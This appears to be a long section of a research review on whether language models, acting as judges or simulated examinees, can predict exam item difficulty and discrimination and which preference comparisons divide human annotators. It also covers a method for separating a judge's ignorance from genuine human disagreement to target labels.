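Pre-calibration assumes that how models respond to an item predicts how people will. Exam boards can test this directly, because they have records of how thousands of students answered each question. They also have good reason to hope it holds, because they normally try out new questions on students before counting them towards anyone's score. These trials can take months, cost money and risk leaking the questions.

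Researchers have tried two methods. In one, the model judges difficulty. It reads a question with the correct answer marked, and either rates the difficulty on a scale or picks which of two questions more people would get wrong. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the pairwise choices into one difficulty score per question. In the other method, the model is a simulated examinee. It answers the questions without seeing the correct answers, often while playing a student of a given level, and the researchers estimate each question's difficulty from the model's responses. Most studies report the correlation between the model-based estimates and the difficulty measured in people, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

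### Two medical licensing exams

Two studies from October 2026 applied these methods to medicine. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) used 667 questions from the USMLE, the licensing exam for US doctors, and 528 from the PANCE, the equivalent for physician assistants. Six open-weight models acted as judges. Each question appeared in at least 40 comparisons, and each judge read every pair in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, each question in the pair got half a win.

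Thirteen models also answered the exam questions. For each answer, the team recorded whether it was right, how much probability the model gave the correct option, and how uncertain the model was. They used 70% of the questions to pick the best model for each signal and to fit a formula that combined the signals. The table shows rank correlations on the remaining 201 and 158 questions.

| Information used | USMLE | PANCE |
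|---|---|---|
| Simple features, such as length and number of options | 0.228 | 0.100 |
| Features and difficulty ratings | 0.357 | 0.424 |
| Features and simulated examinees | 0.379 | 0.403 |
| Features and pairwise judgments | 0.425 | 0.450 |
| Features, pairwise judgments and simulated examinees | 0.447 | 0.480 |
| All of these | 0.436 | 0.494 |
| Claude Opus 5, one rating per question | 0.443 | 0.488 |

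The best entry in a 2024 competition on the same USMLE questions reached 0.25. Pairwise judgment was the best single signal on both exams. Adding simulated examinees gave a gain small enough to be due to chance.

Pairwise scoring had an advantage over ratings, because judges read each question once to rate it but at least 80 times to compare it with others. With only five comparisons per question, the pairwise scores from the best judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, were still more accurate than its ratings on the USMLE (a correlation of 0.384 against 0.349) but not on the PANCE (0.402 against 0.411). Most judges came within about 5% of their final correlation after 10 to 15 comparisons per question.

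More comparisons did not make up for a poor judge. The older Gemma 3 27B reached only 0.17 on the USMLE and 0.06 on the PANCE with all 40 comparisons. It gave the same verdict in both orders for more than 80% of pairs but was right on only 56% of them on the USMLE and 53% on the PANCE, so a consistent judge can still be wrong about what people find hard. The Bradley–Terry fit uses no human data, but a developer would need some to know to choose Gemma 4 over Gemma 3.

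Even Gemma 4 picked the harder of two questions only 64% of the time. Its accuracy passed 80% only for pairs with the widest gap in difficulty.

### Right order, wrong scale

In the companion study, *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had 12 models rate the difficulty of the test questions as percentiles, so accurate ratings would average about 50. On the PANCE, the ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12 and never exceeded 58. They still had a rank correlation of 0.421 with human difficulty, which is possible because rank correlation depends only on the order of the ratings.

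In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with 1,443 reading and writing questions that a college admissions test had classed as easy, medium or hard. At its default setting, GPT-5 labelled 57% of the hard questions easy, 43% medium and none hard. The older GPT-4.1, at its best setting, labelled 43% of the hard questions correctly. GPT-5's agreement with the true levels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.41 with minimal reasoning to 0.20 with a medium amount. Wang and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that finds the questions easy underestimates how hard they are for students. In a separate test, telling GPT-5 to respond as a weak student raised its agreement from 0.14 to 0.43, but such instructions had mixed effects on the other models.

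A compressed scale is good enough for a developer who only wants to sort questions from easy to hard. Ranking questions by information requires more accurate difficulty estimates. If a judge places every question too low on the scale, the formula will select the wrong ones even when their order is correct.

Human data can make a model's difficulty estimates more accurate without improving how it ranks questions. Xiong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5 several hundred questions with their measured difficulties and had it write a guide for each exam explaining what makes questions hard. The guides emphasised misleading clues, several defensible options and, especially for the PANCE, facts that a student can't work out from the case, such as that Wilson disease rules out a copper contraceptive coil. They put little weight on length. With the guide, Opus 5 sorted USMLE questions into five difficulty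 bands more accurately (agreement rose from 0.20 to 0.33), but its rank correlation slipped from 0.443 to 0.436. All five commercial models ranked questions slightly worse with the guides on both exams.

### Simulated classrooms

Simulated students predicted difficulty much better in school mathematics. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 631 multiple-choice questions from NAEP, a national assessment of US pupils that publishes the share who answer each question correctly. The method involves no training. Ten open-weight models each simulated a class of 300 pupils at four skill levels, from Below Basic to Advanced.

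Averaged over all ten models, the simulated share of correct answers correlated with the real share at 0.73 in grade 4, 0.72 in grade 8 and 0.74 in grade 12. The paper's headline figures of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 come from three Gemma models that the researchers picked for their good results, and picking models this way requires human data. When the researchers asked the models directly what percentage of pupils would succeed, the correlations were between −0.14 and 0.14. This looks like the reverse of the medical results, but these models were older, and one of them, Gemma 3 27B, also judged the medical questions poorly.

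Models that were weaker at mathematics often imitated pupils better. Gemma 2 27B solved 74% of the questions when answering for itself, and its simulated class reached a correlation of 0.78 in grade 12. Qwen2.5 32B solved 93% and reached only 0.51. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve almost everything struggles to reproduce pupils' mistakes. Mathematical ability can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B solved about as many questions as each other (81% and 83%), but Llama's correlations were only 0.42 to 0.44, while Gemma's were at least 0.70.

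Arbitrary details of the prompt also affected the correlation. When Gemma 2 9B simulated classes of 50 pupils, giving the pupils varied first names raised the grade 4 correlation from 0.62 to 0.72. When all 50 shared one name, the grade 12 correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 depending on the name.

*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced general levels such as "Basic" with a list of what each student can and can't do. The study used 15 fraction-subtraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered. Earlier researchers had broken the problems down into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of mastered and unmastered skills. Each prompt described one combination in words and told the model to predict the exact answers such a student would write.

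The team tested eight model configurations in three conditions: with no skill profile, with all 32 profiles equally likely, and with the profiles in the same proportions as among the real students. The table gives rank correlations with human difficulty for five of the configurations.

| Model | No profile | Equally likely profiles | Real proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, with reasoning | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
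| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The real proportions came from the same 536 students whose results were the benchmark, so the last column is an upper limit on what such information can add. The correlations are also imprecise because there are only 15 problems. A measured 0.86 is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.95.

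Here the models that reason before answering did best, unlike in the NAEP study, probably because of the prompt. A skill profile specifies what a student gets wrong, and a capable model can follow it, whereas a model told only to play a weak student has to work that out itself. Profiles also made the simulated students more varied. Without them, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only 5 different sets of right and wrong answers for its 536 students. With equally likely profiles, it produced 133, about half the 267 found among the real students.

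Item response theory contributed little to either study's success. Both used one-parameter models, which rank questions in the same order as the share of correct answers when every student answers every question. The information about difficulty therefore has to come from the simulated students' answers.

### Training on students' real answers

The closest match to human difficulty on a large set of questions came from a model trained on human responses. In *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, Ormerod and Kim (2026) had 13.9 million student answers to 4,848 mathematics questions, an average of about 2,860 per question. They divided student ability into 20 bands, labelled from "Foundational" to "Elite mastery", and trained Qwen3.5 9B to predict how likely a student in each band was to choose each of the four options. They used these predictions to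 reconstruct each question's response curve and estimate its parameters.

On 730 questions built from templates absent from the training data, the predicted difficulties correlated with the real ones at 0.85. The better of two models trained to predict difficulty directly from the text reached 0.75. The predicted difficulties were typically off by 0.55, on a scale where students' abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. A question with a discrimination of 2 still provides 75% of its maximum information with an error of that size, so estimates this accurate would be good enough for adaptive selection.

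### Discrimination is another matter

The same model predicted discrimination with a correlation of only 0.31, slightly below the 0.34 and 0.35 of the two text-based models. This was disappointing because *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Ormerod, 2026), which reported an earlier and smaller test, had described the approach as seemingly "particularly effective at modeling item discrimination". Ormerod and Kim think the correlation was low because sorting students into bands blurred the slopes of the curves.

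Models also do badly without bands, so bands can't be the only problem. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams. It defined a question's discrimination as the correlation between getting that question right and the total test score. Questions for lower-level learners discriminate better on average (0.41 at the lowest level tested, 0.24 at the highest), so a model could predict discrimination well just by recognising the level. To prevent this, the paper compared questions only within each level.

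They first asked the models to estimate discrimination directly, using four versions of the prompt. Across the 168 combinations of model and prompt, the median correlation was 0.012 and the best was 0.172. Showing GPT-5.5 four worked examples raised its correlation across all questions from 0.13 to 0.26 but lowered its correlation within levels from 0.10 to 0.04. GPT-5.5 had learned the typical values for each level from the examples, but not which questions discriminate best within a level.

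Chen and colleagues then treated the 168 combinations as respondents. For each question, they calculated how strongly a correct answer was associated with a high score on the other questions at that level. The result correlated with human discrimination at 0.231, so a question that separates strong models from weak ones is slightly more likely to separate strong students from weak ones. Most of this correlation came from differences between models, and little came from prompts to act as a low-, medium- or high-proficiency student.

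This is the nearest exam equivalent of estimating discrimination from a judge panel, though it used 42 models and a typical panel has five to nine. If a developer picks the 20% of a pool with the highest predicted discrimination, and the values are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.23 gives 23% of the gain in average discrimination that perfect knowledge would give, and a correlation of 0.31 gives 31%.

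The table sets the main methods against the human data they use. The exams differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Method | Human data needed | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging, medical exams | None to fit the scores, some to find a good judge | 0.42–0.44 | Not estimated |
| Simulated classes, average of ten models | None for training | 0.72–0.74 | Not estimated |
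| Skill profiles, best model | None, but experts must list the skills | 0.86 | Not estimated |
| Pooled answers of 42 models | None | Not reported | 0.23 |
| Model trained on student answers | 10.2 million answers | 0.85 | 0.31 |

### Without an answer key

All these methods rely on an answer key. The difficulty judges saw the correct answer, the researchers used it to grade the simulated students, and Ormerod and Kim included it in their prompts. A preference comparison has no answer key, and the developer wants to know how people's choices will split.

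Pairwise judgment is the easiest method to adapt to choosing comparisons for annotation. A developer could ask a judge which of two comparisons would split people more evenly, then combine the verdicts with a Bradley–Terry model. The finding that 10 to 15 pairings per item are nearly as good as 40 concerns the method more than the subject, so it may well carry over. The correlations might not hold, because the exam judges could look for whatever would draw students away from a known answer.

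The curse of knowledge probably carries over to comparisons in which one answer contains a mistake. A strong judge that spots a bug in a program at once will rate the comparison as easy, even if half the annotators would miss the bug.

A developer could simulate annotators by describing their tastes instead of their skills, and nobody would have to grade their choices between A and B. But Zhou and colleagues had a list of five skills, and they could check that simulated students with more skills scored higher. There is no agreed list of the tastes that matter for a chatbot's answers, and the developer couldn't run the same check because a taste, such as a preference for brevity, doesn't make an annotator better or worse. The developer would also have to ask people about their tastes to learn how common each one is.

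The simulated pupils in the NAEP study predicted fairly well how many real pupils would get a question wrong, but not which wrong answer they would pick. The most popular wrong answer was the same in both groups for only 31% to 47% of questions, when guessing among the three or four wrong options would give 25% to 33%. Picking among wrong answers is the part of an exam most like choosing between two acceptable replies, because correctness doesn't settle either choice, so models may also be poor at predicting which reply people prefer.

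Estimating how well a question separates stronger from weaker respondents requires a common scale to rank them on, as well as an answer key. Chen and colleagues ranked respondents by how many of the other questions they got right. Preferences have no correct answers to count, and a scale fitted to judges' choices with an item response model may not measure quality.

Training on human responses transfers most directly to choosing comparisons, but it defeats the purpose, because a model that predicts what share of people will choose each answer is already a reward model. At the memory project's 74 cents a label, the 10.2 million answers in Ormerod and Kim's training set would cost about $7.5 million. A developer who could buy that many labels would have little need to choose which comparisons to annotate.

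## Do judges and people find the same comparisons hard?

Without an answer key, a hard comparison is one on which people disagree. Model judges can identify these comparisons before anyone labels them only if the judges disagree or have low confidence on the same ones. Even a judge that always picks the answer most people prefer might not show whether they prefer it by 95 to 5 or by 55 to 45.

Studies have reached opposite results on whether models and people find the same items hard. The clearest evidence that they do comes from political science, where coders sort texts by written rules, and the clearest evidence that they don't comes from ratings of news summaries. Researchers have done less direct testing on preference comparisons, and most of the results are discouraging.

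### Texts that divide coders also divide models

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 published political science studies. Each task was a yes-or-no question about 100 texts, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. The three authors, all doctoral students, labelled every text independently and did not discuss difficult cases. Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, followed the same written instructions, known as a codebook.

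The team measured disagreement among the models with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering yes. It is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. It is also twice the factor P(1 − P) in the information formula. In the seven tasks where the coders agreed more, the models' average impurity was 0.075 on texts the coders labeled unanimously and 0.250 on texts where the coders disagreed. In the other seven tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

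With 13 models, one dissenter gives an impurity of 0.14 and two give 0.26. On average, then, the models disagreed about as much as an 11–2 vote on the texts that divided the coders. Ranking texts by impurity would move many of these texts towards the top, but selecting only near-even splits would probably miss most of them.

Three coders give only a rough measure of human disagreement. They will disagree 48% of the time on a text that 80% of coders would mark "yes", and they will all agree 25% of the time on a text that divides coders evenly. This chance variation makes the two groups of texts look more alike than they are, so the link between human and model disagreement is probably stronger than the averages show.

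The coders had predicted this result in a paper, but people from outside the project showed the same pattern. The team recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States and gave each one 20 texts from one task: the ten the models had agreed on most and the ten they had agreed on least. The workers' impurity was 14 percentage points higher on the second group. It was also 10 points higher on texts the coders had disagreed about than on the others.

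In the more reliable tasks, the models agreed with a coder 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed with each other, but only 66% of the time when they didn't. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because any annotator, even one that finds every text equally easy, will match one person less often when people disagree. The impurity figures avoid this problem because they compare the models only with each other.

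Nakamura and colleagues recommend a procedure close to pre-calibration. To find unclear rules in the codebook, several models read a batch of texts and people review those on which the models disagree. For final estimates, they also have people check a random subset for ambiguity, because the models' disagreement misses some ambiguous texts, and they weight those checks by their sampling probability.

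### Summaries that judges rate well but find hard in different places

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found almost no overlap between what model judges and people find hard on SummEval, the dataset on which item-response selection barely reduced the annotation needed when people were the final evaluators. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated each of its 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open-weight models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters then rated the same summaries.

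A summary can be bad without being hard to judge, since every rater may give it a 1. To separate the two, the team used a many-facet Rasch model, which extends the Rasch model to ratings given by several raters on several criteria. For two neighbouring ratings, c and c + 1, the model is

log( P(c + 1) / P(c) ) = θ − ρ − δ − τ.

Here θ is the summary's quality, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and τ is the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. The team fitted the model separately to the human ratings and the judges' ratings.

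The fitted model gives an expected value for every rating. Residual hardness is the average distance between the expected and actual ratings of one summary on one criterion. If the expected ratings are 4.2 for a lenient rater and 3.4 for a strict one, and the actual ratings are 5 and 3, the distances are 0.8 and 0.4, so the residual hardness is 0.6.

Cong and colleagues compared the three experts with the seven judges that had at least 7 billion parameters. The two groups ranked the summaries similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.688 between their quality estimates. For residual hardness, the correlation was only 0.092, so the cases that were hard for the judges were barely more likely than others to be hard for the experts.

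The mismatch between judges and people depended on the criterion. The team called a case hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that group of raters. With the full panels, 75% of consistency ratings were hard for the judges and 51% for people, while 35% of coherence ratings were hard for the judges and 57% for people. There was almost no gap for fluency or relevance. Rating consistency requires checking a summary's claims against the article, which may be difficult for small models, while rating coherence depends more on personal standards. A developer who used these judges to pick hard cases would send people too many consistency cases and too few coherence cases.

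The contrast between 0.688 and 0.092 probably exaggerates the mismatch. The quality estimate combines ratings on all four criteria, while each hardness value covers one criterion and, for the experts, depends on only three ratings. When Cong and colleagues averaged hardness over the four criteria, the correlation for the full panels rose from 0.089 to 0.176, compared with 0.371 for quality. Noise also pulls correlations towards zero. They report a reliability of 0.86 for the human quality estimates and 0.95 for the judges', but don't report one for hardness. But noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.092 only if the hardness measures had a reliability below about 0.2.

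Residual hardness is also different from disagreement, and the study warns against reading it as an item's difficulty parameter. The study's model gives each summary a single quality for all four criteria, so a well-written summary with an invented fact can have a high residual hardness for consistency even if every rater gives it a 1. Among people, hardness closely followed a measure of disagreement (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 across the criteria). Among the judges, the correlations were only 0.37 to 0.62, so their hardness partly reflected something other than a split in the panel. The headline result is therefore weaker evidence about panel splits, which a developer would use to choose comparisons, than it appears.

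### What happens on preference comparisons

An earlier study, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), looked for signs of human disagreement in the output of judges and reward models. It used two datasets with several human labels per comparison. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of the MultiPref comparisons and 24% of the HelpSteer2 comparisons, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

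The team then asked a judge to compare the answers and allowed it to declare a tie. An ideal judge for finding contested comparisons would declare more ties where people were split. The table shows how often the judge they tested named a winner instead.

| How people voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Split over the winner | 73.8% | 57.3% |
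| Split, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when people were split as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when people were split, but the difference disappeared where people on both sides had strong preferences. The judge declared many more ties where people also saw little difference between the answers. A tie from this judge was therefore a better sign of two similar answers, which have a discrimination near zero, than of two different answers that divide people.

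Ordinary reward models did no better. Zhang and colleagues treated a small gap between a model's scores for two answers as a prediction that people would disagree. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divisive comparison ranks as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the reward models, including two leading ones from 2024, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Their score gaps therefore tended to be slightly larger on the comparisons that divided people.

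Training reward models to predict a spread of opinions helped. A model that gave each answer a mean score and a variance reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and one that predicted the full distribution of ratings reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Both were trained on individual annotators' labels, so a developer would need comparisons with several labels each before using this method to choose more.

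In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models directly to estimate the percentage of annotators who would choose a given label. They compared ordinary chat models that answered at once, the same models writing out their reasoning first, and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which are trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. They tested each type in five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

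The team computed the variance p(1 − p) from the estimated share p and correlated it with the variance of the human labels. The table shows the results for prompts without worked examples, on preferences in HelpSteer2 and on a dataset of possible hate speech.

| Method | Preferences | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models answering at once, average | 0.143 | 0.362 |
| Chat models reasoning first, average | 0.177 | 0.363 |
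| Reasoning-trained models, average | 0.136 | 0.374 |
| Best single model | 0.230 | 0.461 |
| Small model (DeBERTa) trained on human labels | 0.020 | 0.554 |

Reasoning did little for either task on average. The three types differed more on a separate set of items where at least a third of annotators had voted against the majority. There, written-out reasoning brought a chat model's estimate closer to the real split in 70% of matched tests, while reasoning-trained models were closer than chat models in only 18%. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two largest models gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning-trained model worked from the annotation guideline as if everyone would apply it the same way, while the chat model considered people's different backgrounds. They suggest that training on problems with one correct answer encourages the reasoning-trained model's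 approach.

Every method was weak on preferences. By the same rough rule as for exam discrimination, a correlation of 0.18 would give a developer about 18% of the gain from knowing exactly which comparisons are most divisive. Part of the problem is chance variation in the human data. If 80% of people prefer one answer, five annotators will still split 3–2 about a quarter of the time, and no model can predict these chance splits. This may be one reason even the small model trained on human labels scored close to zero.

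*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a panel of 17 judges on 17,325 Chatbot Arena comparisons. The panel's majority disagreed with the human verdict 34% of the time. Several measures of the panel's uncertainty predicted these disagreements, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.70. The best measure combined how undecided the panel was, how far each judge departed from what the other judges' answers implied, and how much the verdicts changed when the responses swapped places or the instructions changed. In the half of the comparisons with the lowest uncertainty on this measure, the majority still disagreed with the human verdict 19.5% of the time.

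So a panel's uncertainty carries some information about human votes on ordinary preference comparisons. But when the panel's choice differs from the human vote, people may have been divided, or nearly all of them may have preferred the answer that most judges rejected. Ba and colleagues do not separate these cases. A direct test would compare how judges and people split on the same comparisons. Researchers could run it on MultiPref without buying any labels.

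### Rules, stronger judges and the choice of signal

The studies' results differ partly because some instructions leave less to the annotator's judgment than others. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several models reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with the coders. Much of the original disagreement had come from gaps in the instructions, which both people and models were reading. When annotators choose the answer they like better, many disagreements come from personal tastes that a judge has no access to.

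*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) varied only the criterion and kept the answers, judges and people the same. Five judges and three people rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
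| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On task quality, the correlation between judges' and people's scores was 88% as high as the correlation between different people's scores. On the other two criteria, which the paper classes as subjective, it was 58% and 66% as high, although the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did. These correlations don't measure difficulty. But a comparison is close for a judge when the judge gives both answers about the same score, so judges that score by their own standard will find different comparisons close than people do.

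Models and people may find the same comparisons hard even without a written rule. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models an "uncertain" option in comparisons about legal philosophy, a field with few settled answers, and found that they were uncertain on the same dimensions as human annotators. However, this result only covers broad types of question, and a developer needs to know which individual comparisons are contested.

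Judge quality also matters, because weak models can disagree simply because they fail to follow instructions. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B agreed less with the coders when given the longer codebook than when given the shorter one. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other. Small judges may also have weakened the SummEval result, where no judge exceeded 14 billion parameters. However, the correlation for hardness fell from 0.089 to 0.039 when Cong and colleagues removed the judges below 7 billion parameters and kept all the human raters.

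Much stronger models still have trouble with cases that people find easy. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rate summaries of computer code. When all three human raters had given a summary the same score for content, the models' agreement with that score was only 0.52 to 0.68, again on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models were not consistently better than GPT-4-turbo, the best judge in the original study.

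On the summaries that had divided people most, the judges seemed to do better than people. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median human score was 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement among the people was close to zero. He and colleagues traced this gap to how the summaries had been selected. They were chosen because those particular raters had disagreed, which guaranteed low agreement among the raters but not for a judge that had no part in the selection. When the researchers replaced the judge with a held-out person, that person had a similar lead. A developer who tests judges on contested comparisons should therefore use one group of people to identify those comparisons and another to evaluate the judges.

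The studies also infer difficulty from different signals. A judge's tie or low confidence shows how unsure it is about which answer wins, and this need not match how divided people are. Ni and colleagues give the example of a 60–40 split, where a model that predicts the majority label with full confidence is right about the majority, but its confidence hides the 40% who disagree.

Asking one model the same question many times has a similar weakness. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 40 answers per model on the emotion expressed in each of 2,000 Reddit comments. The spread of each model's answers correlated at only 0.20 to 0.24 with the spread of human labels, while a small model trained on human labels for the same task reached 0.47. In the tests by Ni and colleagues, asking a model for a percentage predicted human disagreement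 better than counting its repeated answers in 95% of matched comparisons. A developer with only one judge is probably better off asking it what share of people would prefer each answer. With several capable judges, the split between them is also worth using, since it worked well in the political science tasks.

### Hard for which people?

Even a perfect measure of human disagreement would depend on which people the developer hired. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined MultiPref, where two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each comparison. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons.

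Agreement within one group of annotators can make a comparison look easy even when another group disagrees with its verdict. On 2,885 comparisons, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers, but the two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of them, counting ties, and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

This doesn't prove that experts and crowd workers have different tastes. Suppose every annotator picks the more popular answer with probability 0.8, the rate that fits the repeated choices in the memory project. Two pairs of annotators would then both be unanimous 46% of the time, and in 11% of those cases they would pick opposite winners by chance. Jha does not compare the results with randomly splitting the same four people into pairs, which would show how much of the difference comes from expertise. Either way, two matching labels are only weak evidence that a comparison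 is easy.

The judges' verdicts are better evidence that the two groups differ. Jha tested three open-weight models, two from Qwen and one from Google, and all agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Where the two groups' majority labels differed, one Qwen model matched the crowd's label 46% of the time and the experts' 34% of the time. The cause of the gap is unknown. Noisier expert labels could produce it, and Jha first favoured that explanation, but withdrew it because it predicted a larger gap for judges with steadier verdicts, and their gap was smaller.

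If a judge's uncertainty reflects the same standards as its verdicts, judges like these will be better at finding comparisons that are hard for crowd workers than ones that are hard for experts. This is a drawback for developers, because selecting comparisons saves the most money when experts label them. Looking for closely matched systems would not help a developer find the comparisons on which experts and crowd workers differ, because the two groups differed about as often when the systems were far apart in quality as when they were close.

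The way a developer prompts the judges can matter more than which people the judges resemble. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the three judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons. When only the required output format changed, from a structured object to a single character, one judge agreed with its earlier verdicts 47% of the time. Unless the developer controls for such effects, a panel may appear to split over a comparison when its members are only reacting differently to the format.

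A developer can check whether judges find the same comparisons hard as the people it plans to hire, but the check is expensive. Five labels on each of 200 randomly chosen comparisons would cost $740 at the memory project's 74 cents per label, half the price of 2,000 single labels. The developer could then estimate the correlation between human and judge disagreement to within about 0.14. That is precise enough to recognise a strong correlation but not to distinguish 0.1 from 0.2, the range in which most of the results on preferences fall.

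## Is a contested comparison worth a human label?

A judge that gives each of two answers a 50% chance of being preferred may be unable to predict which one people would choose, or it may have correctly predicted that they are evenly divided. More labels would remove the first kind of uncertainty, called ignorance or epistemic uncertainty, but not the second, called disagreement or aleatoric uncertainty.

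A model judge can be uncertain about a comparison because it can't answer the question or because people differ on it. An ensemble of reward models can separate these two cases, but a developer who uses a commercial model as a judge usually sees only one prediction, so ranking comparisons by the judge's uncertainty mixes them.

### Counting a judge's prediction as labels

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates ignorance from disagreement without access to the judge's inner workings. The judge predicts the share q of people who would choose answer A. The method then treats this prediction as if it were λ human labels, called pseudo-labels, and adds any real ones. With c_A real votes for A and c_B for B, the totals are

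α_A = λq + c_A and α_B = λ(1 − q) + c_B.

These totals define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value of the true share p. The best estimate of p is m = α_A / α₀, where α₀ = α_A + α_B is the total evidence.

A regression estimates λ using items people have already labelled. Its inputs include the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, and how closely the item resembles labelled ones. λ is high when the judge has predicted people's votes well on similar items.

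The uncertainty about the next label then splits into two parts:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I.

H is entropy, which is highest for an even split. E[H(p)] is the average entropy over the plausible values of p, and it measures disagreement. I is how much one more label is expected to reveal about p, and it measures ignorance. Ranking by the judge's total uncertainty uses H(m), which depends on the estimate m but not on the evidence behind it.

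Take two comparisons, both with an estimate of 50%. The evidence is worth 5 labels for one and 50 for the other.

| | Evidence worth 5 labels | Evidence worth 50 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Disagreement | 0.87 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Ignorance | 0.13 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Typical error in the estimated share | 20 points | 7 points |
| Reduction in expected squared error from one label | 0.25/36 = 0.0069 | 0.25/2601 = 0.0001 |

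Suppose two comparisons both have an estimate of 50%, with evidence worth 5 labels for the first and 50 for the second. A vote for A raises the first estimate to 58.3% (3.5/6) and the second to 51.0% (26/51). In general, one label reduces the expected squared error by m(1 − m)/(α₀ + 1)², where m is the estimate and α₀ is the number of labels the evidence is worth. The reduction is therefore about 72 times as large for the first comparison. A comparison with an estimate far from 50% can also be a better choice for labeling than one at 50%. If the judge predicts 90% and the evidence is worth 5 labels, one more label reduces the expected squared error by 0.09/36, or 26 times as much as for a 50% estimate with evidence worth 50.

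In simulations, Lail generated 2,000 items from the model itself and gave each between 0 and 10 labels. When the items differed in evidence only through these label counts, ranking by entropy fell 35 percentage points short of the best possible error reduction, but it achieved the best possible reduction when every item had the same evidence.

### Weighted dice and ambiguous sentences

Lail tested the method on a real judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, using 500 three-sided dice in place of human annotators. Each roll stood for one annotator's label, and the dice had known biases, so the true split of labels was known. The judge read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. The description gave no information, weak information, the direction of the bias, or strong information.

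The estimate of ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the die's true randomness, while the estimate of disagreement had a correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the randomness. With more rolls, estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052 and estimated disagreement barely changed. A working decomposition should behave this way, but the regression's inputs included how informative each description was, which a developer wouldn't have.

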